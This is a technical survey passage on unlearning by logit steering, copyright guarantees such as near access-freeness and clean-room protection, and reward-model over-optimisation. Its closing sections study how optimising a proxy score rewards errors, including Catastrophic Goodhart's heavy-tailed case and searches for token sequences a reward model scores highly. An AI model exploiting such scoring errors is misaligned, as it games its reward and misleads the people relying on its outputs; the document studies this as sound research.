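A weaker assumption is that α times the small log ratio is always within ε of the large one. Before renormalising, each token's probability is then within a factor of e^ε of the retrained model's. Renormalising can change it by another factor of up to e^ε, so the steered and retrained models' log probabilities differ by at most 2ε per token. With ε = 0.1, the difference over a 200-token text could be up to 40 nats, which would make the text about 2 × 10^17 times as likely under the steered model as under the retrained one.

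This limit applies to max-divergence. The limit on KL divergence is far lower, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, the KL divergence is at most ε²/2 per token. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.005 nats per token, or 1 nat over 200 tokens. If the KL divergence is 1 nat, the steered model can recite a passage half the time only if the retrained model recites it at least 3.5 per cent of the time.

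A passage can come close to the 40-nat limit only if nearly every token in it is unlikely under the retrained model, and such a passage remains extremely rare even after the increase. If the retrained model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the same errors add at most about 7 nats.

An error of 0.1 at every token would therefore be a good result, but errors are likely to be much larger on the text that matters. In the example with α = 1, the steered model gave the right answer a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a log ratio of 1.6. If the same happened at 20 tokens in a row, the steered model would give the passage a probability of about one in a million, compared with 1 in 10^20 for the retrained model. The steered model would still be a large improvement on the base model, which would recite the passage 12 per cent of the time. Benchmark scores average over many questions, so they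 give little information about the worst errors.

### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy (2026) generalized the method from their finance work in *Divergence Decoding* and tested it on both benchmarks. For TOFU, the base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the auxiliaries were 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They trained the expert on the retain set and the anti-expert on both sets. TOFU's retain set is about nine times larger than its forget set, so an anti-expert trained only on the forget set would differ from the expert mainly because it had seen less data. For MUSE, where the sets are closer in size, they trained each 1.3-billion-parameter auxiliary on only one set.

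The linear version is the usual ratio formula. The rank-based version sorts tokens by how strongly the anti-expert favours them over the expert and blocks the top *k*. Because it ignores the size of the difference, it blocks *k* tokens at every step, even where the two models almost agree. Giving the blocked tokens a probability of zero would make forgotten text infinitely surprising and therefore easy to detect with a membership test. For the privacy measurements, Merchant and Levy instead lowered the blocked tokens' logits to the *k*th largest logit in the base model's original output.

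The table shows results on TOFU with 10 per cent of the authors in the forget set. A high memorisation score means little of the forget set remains, and a high privacy score means the model is hard to distinguish from the retrained one in membership tests. Utility is measured relative to the original model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
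|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank-based, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Reinforced model | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
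| Logit difference with a reversed assistant | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The linear version is clearly the better imitation of the retrained model, with close scores in every column. The rank-based version has the best overall score, higher than the retrained model's, because the benchmark gives higher scores to models that forget more than a retrained model would. Merchant and Levy ran the competing methods themselves and searched for good settings, but the developers of those methods might have found better ones.

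The best value of α gives a rough check on UCD's proposition. The privacy score peaked at α = 1.4 to 1.5 with the 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and at 1.2 with the 3-billion-parameter ones. If α = 1/m, then *m* is about 0.7 for the smaller auxiliaries and 0.8 for the larger ones, so the larger ones seem to reproduce more of the large model's change, as expected. But a peak in an average score can't show that *m* is the same for every token.

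On MUSE, Divergence Decoding did only marginally better than the strongest competitors on questions about the news articles, and it was less effective than some of them at preventing verbatim copying. Merchant and Levy suggest that the auxiliaries help most when forgetting requires some understanding of the question, as with TOFU's longer, more complex questions. Copied text is easier to recognise, and simple filters or classifiers can work very well on it.

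A test with much cruder auxiliary models supports this explanation. Merchant and Levy replaced the small language models with trigram models, which predict each token from how often it followed the previous two tokens. Trigram models add almost no computation. They worked well against verbatim copying but failed almost completely on TOFU. On MUSE's questions, they did best when the question resembled the original article.

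Auxiliary models from other families, used with a conversion between vocabularies, did worse on TOFU. The best overall scores were 0.59 with both OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 and 0.56 with Qwen 3, all below NPO's 0.67.

In both UCD and Divergence Decoding, the developers chose α using benchmark results that depend on comparisons with the retrained model. This is common practice. For example, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) picks each method's settings by a combination of utility and TOFU's forget quality. Outside a benchmark, the developer has no retrained model and can't tune α this way.

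Merchant and Levy found that many settings work well. With the 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the overall score stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 for every α they tried from 1.3 to 4. But as α increased over that range, the model forgot more and became a worse imitation of one that never saw the data. The memorisation score rose from 0.53 to 0.83 while the privacy score fell from its peak of 0.96 to 0.63, and these changes offset each other in the overall score.

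### Asking the same question many times

Sampling one answer per question can miss information that the model gives only occasionally. If a model gives the forgotten answer 1 per cent of the time, one attempt will almost certainly miss it, but 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

Merchant and Levy therefore ran Leak@K, a test that draws several answers to each TOFU question and checks whether any contains the forgotten information. The right standard is again the retrained model, which will sometimes guess correctly given many tries. The distilled version of Divergence Decoding matched the retrained model, and Merchant and Levy describe the linear and rank-based versions as competitive.

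The result is good evidence that the low scores weren't just an effect of looking at one answer at a time, but it applies only to the steered output. The linear and rank-based versions leave the base model's weights unchanged, so the information comes back when someone runs the base model without the auxiliaries. For this reason, Ren and colleagues classify methods based on logit differences as suppression.

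### Forgetting too much

A model over-forgets when it gives something a lower probability than the retrained model would. In the example with two answers, this happened at α = 3. Over-forgetting may do little harm when the aim is to prevent toxic text, but it introduces a new error when the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data.

Merchant and Levy illustrate this with backtesting, in which an analyst tests a trading strategy on past data. A model trained on data about the 2008 financial crisis will make the strategy look better than it was, so the analyst wants to remove the influence of that data. Suppose the right probability of a recession, given only what people knew beforehand, was 20 per cent, and the model gives 90 per cent. Correct steering divides the odds by 36, from 9 to 1/4. If the log ratio is 1.5 times its correct size, steering divides the odds by 216 and the probability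 falls to 4 per cent. That is lower than a well-informed person would have estimated at the time, so the backtest is now wrong in the other direction.

Detecting this requires knowing what the retrained model would have output. In their earlier finance experiments, Merchant and Levy selected 41 large takeovers that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model usually recalled and a 4-billion-parameter one usually didn't. They prompted the large model to suggest companies the buyer might acquire, as if it were the end of the previous year. Steering made the model name the real target significantly less often. At α = 2, steering lowered the score on a general knowledge test only from 77.9 to 77.6, while blocking 250 tokens at each step lowered it to 75.1.

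Analysts could have foreseen some of these takeovers, so a model with no later knowledge should sometimes name the real targets. The experiment had no retrained model to compare against, so it can't show whether the steered model named them too rarely.

In the same work, formatting differences between the models caused problems. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." and one of the small models assigns high probability to a stock ticker there, the ratio reflects this difference in layout, which can outweigh the effect of the missing knowledge or push the output in an unintended direction. Merchant and Levy reduced the problem by training the small models on questions and answers that the large model had written.

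### Putting the result back into the weights

Merchant and Levy also used distillation to train a single model to behave like the three combined. The teacher is the linear version of Divergence Decoding with a fixed α. The student starts as a copy of the base model and trains on the forget set to reduce the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's.

The student scored 0.73 overall on TOFU, compared with 0.78 for its teacher and 0.67 for the best of the earlier methods. Its memorisation score of 0.51 was about as close to the retrained model's 0.53 as the teacher's was. It scored somewhat lower than the teacher on privacy and utility, possibly because it trained only on the forget set and nothing in that training preserved its other behaviour. On MUSE it also beat earlier methods on questions about the articles, although good settings were harder to find.

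Merchant and Levy measured the size of the training signal in each layer to see which parts of the network the training would change. The signal was present in every layer and largest in the middle ones, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. They conclude that distillation changes more than the final layers. But they took this measurement before changing any weights, so it shows only where training would act. Finding out what the model still knows after training would take a relearning test.

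The choice between steering and distillation depends partly on cost. Steering has a price at every token the model writes, while distillation has a single price at the start. Merchant and Levy estimate that distillation becomes cheaper once the model has generated more than

E × D × (1 + 3N / 2n)

tokens, where *D* is the size of the forget set in tokens, *E* the number of passes over it, and *N* and *n* the sizes of the large model and each small one. For the MUSE news articles, with 0.8 million tokens, five passes, a 7-billion-parameter base model and 1.3-billion-parameter auxiliaries, this is about 36 million tokens. A busy chatbot would pass that point quickly, but a single backtest may never reach it.

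Steering doesn't have to slow answers noticeably. When Merchant and Levy ran the small models on separate processors alongside the large one, most combinations took less than 0.1 per cent longer to generate a text. The extra processors still cost money, and the total computation rose roughly in line with the size of the small models.

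## Can a model meet a closeness guarantee and still copy?

Near access-freeness, a criterion for copyright protection, limits how far a model may diverge, on any prompt, from a safe model trained without a given copyrighted work. This should make copying very rare, but Aloni Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can satisfy the definition and still output its training data word for word. In one of his constructions, the limit becomes very loose on the prompts that lead to copying. In the other, the limit stays tight for every answer, but the user asks for a great many.

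### Copying from a description

The first construction concerns CP, the main algorithm in Vyas, Kakade and Barak's *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. CP takes two models, each trained on half of the data, gives every output the smaller of their two probabilities, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

CP works with any training procedure, so Cohen chooses an awkward one. It trains an ordinary language model and also stores every training work in a lookup table, under a description of the work's ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the stored work, and otherwise the ordinary model answers. The description contains nothing that copyright protects, because copyright covers the way an author expresses ideas and not the ideas themselves. In Cohen's example, a request for advice in rhyme about getting on in life, coping with fear and loneliness,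 and taking charge of one's actions returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

Suppose the book is in the first half of the data and no other work has the same description. Given that description, the first model returns the book with probability 1 and every other text with probability 0. The second model finds no match in its table, so it uses its ordinary model, which gives the book a probability of, say, 10^−100. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each text leaves 10^−100 for the book and 0 for everything else. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the book a probability of 1.

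This is consistent with what Vyas, Kakade and Barak prove about CP, which is that the max-divergence on each prompt is at most −ln of the total probability left before rescaling. Here that limit is 230 nats, exactly enough to raise 10^−100 to 1. CP's weakness is that the limit depends on how much the two models overlap on each prompt, and on this prompt they hardly overlap. Another algorithm by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, CP-k, draws texts from a model and rejects any whose probability is too many times higher than under a safe model. In a similar construction, CP-k sometimes rejects every draw and never produces an answer.

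Real language models never give a text a probability of exactly zero, which makes a large difference. If the first model gave the book 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 over texts to which the second model gives at least as much probability as the first does, CP would cut the book's probability to about 10^−98. The construction therefore needs a model that leaves almost no probability for anything but the memorised work.

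The margin is much smaller when CP works one token at a time, as it did in Vyas, Kakade and Barak's language experiment. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives its next word a probability of 0.9999, while the other gives that word 0.01. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.01 for the memorised word and at most 0.0001 for all other words together, so CP gives the memorised word a probability of at least 0.99. If the same numbers held for 100 words in a row, the combined model would reproduce all of them at least 37 per cent of the time.

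### Recovering the data a little at a time

Cohen's second construction has one fixed budget for all prompts, which can be as small as the developer likes. The safe model ignores the prompt and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it can't contain anyone's work. The other model stores the training data as a string of bits. When a user sends the number 17, this model outputs the 17th bit with probability slightly above one half.

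With a max-divergence budget of 0.1 nats, the model can output the correct bit with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, so one answer reveals almost nothing. But if the user sends the same number about 2,100 times and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong less than once in 100,000 cases. Recovering 1,000 bits this way, enough for about 125 characters of plain text, takes about 2.1 million answers, and all the bits are correct at least 99 per cent of the time. With a budget of 0.69 nats, which is one bit, the model can output the stored bit every time, so 1,000 prompts are enough.

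The prompts are only numbers and are the same for every dataset, so the user needs no knowledge of the data. The construction works because near access-freeness limits each answer separately but not how many answers a user can collect. Coin flips keep the proof simple, but Cohen notes that a model could hide the same signal in more realistic output.

Cohen designed both training procedures for a proof, and neither resembles how developers train real models. The results show that near access-freeness permits copying, but not how often deployed models copy, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Experiments on image generators have also found copying by a model designed to meet the definition, although Cohen points out that the algorithm tested differed from the published one.

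### Why budgets add up

If each answer is at most e^K times as likely as under the safe model, a particular set of m answers is at most e^(mK) times as likely, because the factors multiply. The total budget is therefore mK, even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers. KL budgets add in the same way, because the log ratio for the whole set is the sum of the log ratios for its answers. With K = 0.1, 50 answers have a total budget of 5 nats, a factor of 148, and 500 answers have a total budget of 50 nats, a factor of about 5 × 10^21.

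The guarantee no longer protects a passage once the total budget reaches the passage's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the safe model. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) measured surprisal for 758 copyrighted passages, using a reference model trained on openly licensed text. The median for a 50-token stretch was about 160 nats.

At 0.5 nats per token, Anchored Decoding, the method of He and colleagues, has a KL budget of 100 nats for a 200-token answer. KL divergence is an average, so reciting the typical stretch with probability *p* uses up only about 160 × *p* nats, and the guarantee allows a probability of up to 63 per cent. Two such answers have a budget of 200 nats, which is too large to rule anything out. At 3 nats per token, the setting that Vijayavallabh attributes to the method's developers, the budget is 600 nats per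 answer, so the guarantee rules nothing out even for a single answer.

A smaller budget per answer allows more answers before the total reaches a given limit. Vijayavallabh studies a rule that draws *n* answers from the reference model and shows the user one of them. Because the chosen answer must be among the draws, no text can become more than *n* times as likely as under the reference model, and the budget per answer is ln *n* regardless of length. With *n* = 64, the budget is 4.16 nats per answer, and the total stays below 160 nats for up to 38 answers.

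The limit of 38 matters when a user pieces a text together from several answers. Even after 10,000 answers, the chance that any single one contains the whole stretch is below 10^−60. Using up the full budget would require a scoring program that helps the user, for example by passing on hidden information through its choice of draft. If the developer can't rule this out, the limit of 38 has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. Vijayavallabh expects few public services to accept such a limit.

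The same work also supports Cohen's view that these methods can help in practice. Vijayavallabh tested Anchored Decoding on nine pairs of reference and memorising models. Near-verbatim copying began only when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passage's average surprisal per token. The guarantee for a 50-token stretch stopped giving any protection at 0.08 to 0.17 times that surprisal. Over the wide range of budgets between these thresholds, the method prevented copying in individual answers without any proof that it would.

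### Tainted models

Cohen calls a training procedure tainted if it lets people copy works whose wording they don't know. The definition requires one fixed method of using the model that works for every possible dataset. Given only the ideas of any work in the dataset, this method must produce something substantially similar to a training work more than 99 per cent of the time.

The order of these conditions matters because a method of use fixed before anyone chooses the data can't contain the wording of the works it will copy. The wording must come from the model, so it would be unfair to blame the user. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted. The user of the lookup table sends the description and keeps the answer, and the user of the biased coins works through the list of numbers.

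By contrast, a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same model isn't tainted. Suppose two poems express the same idea so differently that no text resembles both. A user who knows only the idea gets the same distribution of outputs whichever poem was in the data. The probability that an output resembles the first poem and the probability that it resembles the second add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most one half.

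Cohen argues that any definition worth calling copyright protection must rule out tainted procedures. Near access-freeness does not, so Cohen proposes a replacement.

### Clean-room protection

The replacement is named after an engineering practice. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a specification of what the product must do but doesn't let them see the original. Any similarity to the original then comes from independent work.

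Cohen applies this idea to one copyrighted work at a time and supposes that the model is retrained without that work or anything derived from it. The user works with this clean-room model exactly as they would with the real one. They may send many prompts, edit the results and draw on anything they have read elsewhere, including the missing work.

The definition has two parameters:

- **β** describes the user. A user is β-blameless if, whichever copyrighted work is missing, their final text has a probability of at most β of being substantially similar to that work or to any other copyrighted work that the training data neither contains nor draws on.
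- **κ** describes the protection. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work when using the real model.

Under this definition, people who would rarely copy without the model's help must also rarely copy with it. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it would also copy in the clean room, so the definition does not rule out copying in that case.

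This closes both gaps in near access-freeness. The probability κ applies to the user's final text after any number of prompts, so a user can't get around the limit by collecting answers. The definition also covers prompts that describe a work's ideas. Cohen proves that tainted procedures fail the definition if there are enough ideas that authors can express in many dissimilar ways. A user who knows only a work's ideas is blameless, because without the work in the training data they would have to guess which of the many versions was missing and would rarely be right. With a tainted model, the same user copies more than 99 per cent of the time.

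Cohen conjectures that a careful user could achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion, but doesn't estimate it from data. No one can check blamelessness, not even the user. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, beyond observing that writers do so every day.

### How differential privacy provides it

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one item of data barely changes the probability of any result. The probability may grow by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. Cohen proves that such training gives clean-room protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that for each copyrighted work, at most one item in the dataset is that work or derives from it.

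The proof compares the real world with the clean room:

1. In a golden dataset, removing a work and everything derived from it removes at most one item.
2. By differential privacy, any set of possible models is then at most e^ε times as likely in the real world as in the clean room, plus δ.
3. The same bound holds for anything the user does with the model afterwards, because the user learns about the data only through the model. A blameless user therefore copies that work with a probability of at most e^ε × β + δ.
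4. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works that the dataset contains or draws on, plus β for all other works, gives a total of at most (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

The third step explains why asking many questions doesn't weaken the guarantee. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn, whereas a limit on individual answers gives less protection as a user collects more of them.

The fourth step requires a very small β. Suppose ε = 5 and N = 200,000, ignoring δ. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one in ten risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 in a billion. A bestselling novelist who wants the risk to be one in a billion needs a β of about 3 in 10^17. Cohen gives roughly 10^−6 and 10^−15, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε, about 148. Even the β needed for the toast is close to the limit of what Cohen thinks a careful person can achieve.

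The sum over all N works is pessimistic because most works are irrelevant to any given project. Someone drawing a realistic bird is in no danger of copying the Cat in the Hat, so the relevant N should be much smaller. Cohen expects that further assumptions about ideas and similarity could improve the bound.

Making a dataset golden is harder than deleting duplicates. A golden dataset may contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or one parody of it, but not both, though it may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Buying licences doesn't remove the problem, because a model trained on a licensed parody could still make an unlicensed copy of the original. Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless.

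Fine-tuning an existing model is more realistic because it needs less data. The guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, since a clean-room model built from the same starting model would contain whatever the starting model had memorised.

Differential privacy also protects more than copyright requires. Vyas, Kakade and Barak point out that a model could store its entire training set in its weights without infringing through its outputs, as long as it never produced anything too similar. Differential privacy would forbid such a model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) raises a related objection about privacy. Private training defends against someone who holds the weights, but users of a deployed model usually see only its outputs, so the developer accepts the drawbacks of private training to guard against access that users usually lack. The argument for private training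 is that protection applied to individual outputs weakens with every answer.

### Does the law work this way?

Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), explains that under US law, a work infringes if it is substantially similar to a protected work because someone copied it from that work. A copyright owner must therefore show both similarity and access to the original. Near access-freeness addresses the access requirement. Its developers wanted to show that an output is close to one made without access, but they left open whether courts would accept this.

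Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, argue that the defence based on near access-freeness is legally mistaken, because a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that the defence fails. If an output is substantially similar to a training work, the defendant had access to that work through the model, regardless of what a different model might have written. Cohen thinks near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs less likely.

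In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) object more broadly to near access-freeness and differential privacy. They argue that limiting how much a work may influence a model is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

Near access-freeness is too strict because copyright law permits and even encourages a great deal of influence. Authors may use facts, methods and ideas from protected works. An American court let Universal make a film with much the same plot as the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which the children of feuding Jewish and Irish fathers marry. The Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over their parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A model that had never been trained on the song would be very unlikely to write that parody, so near access-freeness would discourage it. Training the song's own safe model on the song doesn't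 solve the problem, because outputs must also stay close to the safe models for all other works, and those models would need to have learned from the song too.

The limit is too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright. That model would count as safe because its training data excludes the photograph, so keeping another model close to it would not protect Goldsmith.

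Cohen agrees with these points but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent copying, even if they are stricter than necessary and could be improved. This is why the clean room removes derived works as well as the original, and why a golden dataset couldn't contain both the photograph and a portrait based on it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak had already suggested grouping works by content or author and removing related ones together.

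This answers the objection about leniency only if someone can identify which works derive from which. Cohen takes the legal judgments about derivation and similarity as given. The objection about strictness remains, because differential privacy limits a work's influence on lawful parodies as much as on copies. Elkin-Koren and colleagues think such methods would be better used to help courts measure how original a work's elements are than to decide whether the work infringes.

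Cohen also proposes a rule for who should pay when copying happens anyway. US law generally doesn't require intent for infringement, so a user might be liable for copying a work they had never heard of. Under Cohen's rule, the company providing the model would pay if the copied work appeared too often in its training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify about how often the work appeared, whereas nobody can test whether a user was blameless.

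## What if the reference model or the score is wrong?

The exponential tilt is the best trade-off between a score and closeness to a reference model, but it is only as good as those two inputs. A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements and a reference model from a limited set of texts, so both contain errors. A method that searches for high scores will also find answers that score highly by mistake.

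### Best-of-n sampling and over-optimisation

The simplest such search is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. In the restaurant example, "awful" scores 0, "slow" scores 1 and "fine" scores 2. Best-of-4 returns "awful" only if all four draws are "awful", which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. It returns "fine" if at least one draw is "fine", which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. It returns "slow" with the remaining probability, about 0.35.

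These probabilities give an average score of 1.53 and a KL divergence of 0.56 nats from the reference model. The exponential tilt with the same average score has a divergence of 0.53 nats, so best-of-4 is close to the ideal trade-off. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the two methods converge as texts get longer. Their proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the score is a sum over tokens. Neither assumption holds for real models.

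Many papers calculate the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation ranks all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, so the rank *u* of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of n draws then has density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the best of n draws, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln *u*. That average is −1/n.

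*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound, not an exact value. The derivation treats every rank as a different answer, but a probable answer covers a range of ranks. In the restaurant example, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true divergence is 0.56. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when each answer is so unlikely that n draws rarely include the same one twice.

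Beirami and colleagues also prove that, measured by the score, best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80 per cent for n = 4 and 99 per cent for n = 99, so further draws soon add little to the win rate.

Drawing more answers also makes it more likely that one of them has a mistakenly high score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-4 will draw such an answer 0.4 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 will draw at least one 63 per cent of the time.

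Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton built a "real" score and a simpler proxy for it. The two scores were very similar on the starting model's outputs. As optimising for the proxy moved the model away from its starting point, the real score rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola.

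### How a tiny divergence can allow an unlimited score

A KL penalty is meant to keep the model where the score is reliable. Whether it succeeds depends on how often very large errors in the score occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. The paper proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, the average score can be made arbitrarily high while the KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

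The proof makes texts with scores above *t* slightly more common, raising their total probability to c/t. These texts then add at least *c* to the average score. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a score above *t* is 1/t², with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
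|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the average score rises by at least about 10 in every row while the divergence falls towards zero. In the last row, 99,999 texts in 100,000 come from almost the same distribution as before. If true quality has a light tail, its average must approach the reference model's average as the divergence approaches zero, so the whole improvement in the score is error. With the light tail, the same improvement always requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

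The exponential tilt doesn't even exist for a heavy-tailed score. Its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error instead has a light tail and is independent of quality, the optimal model's average quality grows without limit as β falls, provided that quality itself has a light tail and no upper limit. They find a similar contrast when a developer keeps only texts whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality returns to that of the reference model if the error's tail is heavy enough, and grows without limit if it is light enough.

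They examined two reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a language model's output.

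They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only 0.026. This is far from the heavy-tailed case, where a large gain requires almost no divergence.

A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and quality are probably not independent. Their theorem shows only that bad low-divergence solutions exist, and training may not find them. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the score. Ordinary over-optimisation can still happen, because an answer can get the maximum score by mistake.

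### Calibrating the score on known answers

One remedy is to measure how reliable a score is before deciding how much weight to give it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the logarithmic opinion pool, which multiplies models together after raising each one to a power. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, treats a reward model as another member of the pool and allows any set of powers, including negative ones:

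new probability ∝ model₁^w₁ × model₂^w₂ × … × exp(w × score)

The program draws candidates from one of the models and chooses among them so that the result approximates this distribution. It adjusts the powers to make correct candidates more likely on a small set of questions with known answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this method with a faulty score on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired a model that answers 63.4 per cent correctly with an artificial score whose accuracy they could set. They set the powers on 200 questions and tested the combination on 4,041 others, where it generally did better than either the model or the score alone. When the score's accuracy fell below about 40 per cent, roughly the level of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative power, so its usually wrong choices helped to rule answers out.

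A second test combined scores from four small language models on primary-school word problems. One model wrote the candidate answers and all four scored them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-n column shows results for the strongest of several scores tested.

| Model writing the candidates | Alone | Best-of-n | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, top candidate |
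|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The gains over best-of-n are small, and they disappear when the strongest model generates the candidates. Phi-3.5 alone does better than any pool in which another model generates the candidates. When Gemma generated them, calibration gave Phi-3.5's score a power of 33.9 and Gemma's a power close to zero, so the pool was mostly using Phi-3.5 to score Gemma's candidates.

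Adding models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect for questions with two possible answers, assuming that the log ratio of the probabilities each model gives to the right and wrong answers follows a normal distribution. If a single model is right 84 per cent of the time, ten independent models combined are right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the correlation between any two models is 0.5, ten combined are right only 91 per cent of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above about 92 per cent.

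Calibration requires trustworthy answers to questions like the ones the model will face. Such answers are easy to find for arithmetic, but much harder to find for qualities such as honesty or safety, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

### Adapting the search to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the search to each prompt, using only the scores of the candidates. They compare two ways of weighting a candidate. Soft best-of-n uses the exponential weight exp(score/β), as in the tilt. A more cautious method uses a weight that grows only in proportion to the score. Their own method, Best-of-Tails, uses a family of weights that runs from one to the other:

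weight = (1 + (a − 1) × score/β)^(1/(a − 1))

As *a* approaches 1, this weight becomes exponential in the score, and at *a* = 2 it is linear. At β = 0.1, the exponential weight of a candidate scoring 1 is 148 times that of one scoring 0.5. The ratio is 2.9 at *a* = 1.5 and 1.8 at *a* = 2.

The program chooses *a* based on how the best scores are spread. Hsu and colleagues call a prompt "heavy-tailed" when many candidates score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues define the term differently, and their definition can't apply here because scores lie between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues argue that on heavy-tailed prompts an exponential weight mostly picks out errors in the score, and that when high scores are rare, a cautious weight makes too little use of the few good candidates.

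The program measures the tail with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for extreme values. It ranks the candidates by score, divides candidate K + 1's distance from the maximum score by the distance of each of the top K candidates, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If K is 2, the maximum score is 1, and a prompt's top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the estimate is the average of ln(0.10/0.01) and ln(0.10/0.02), which is 1.96. For a second prompt with scores of 0.91, 0.905 and 0.90, it is only 0.08. The program then sets *a* to 1 + estimate/(estimate + pivot). With a pivot of 0.1, *a* is 1.95 for the first prompt and about 1.44 for the second.

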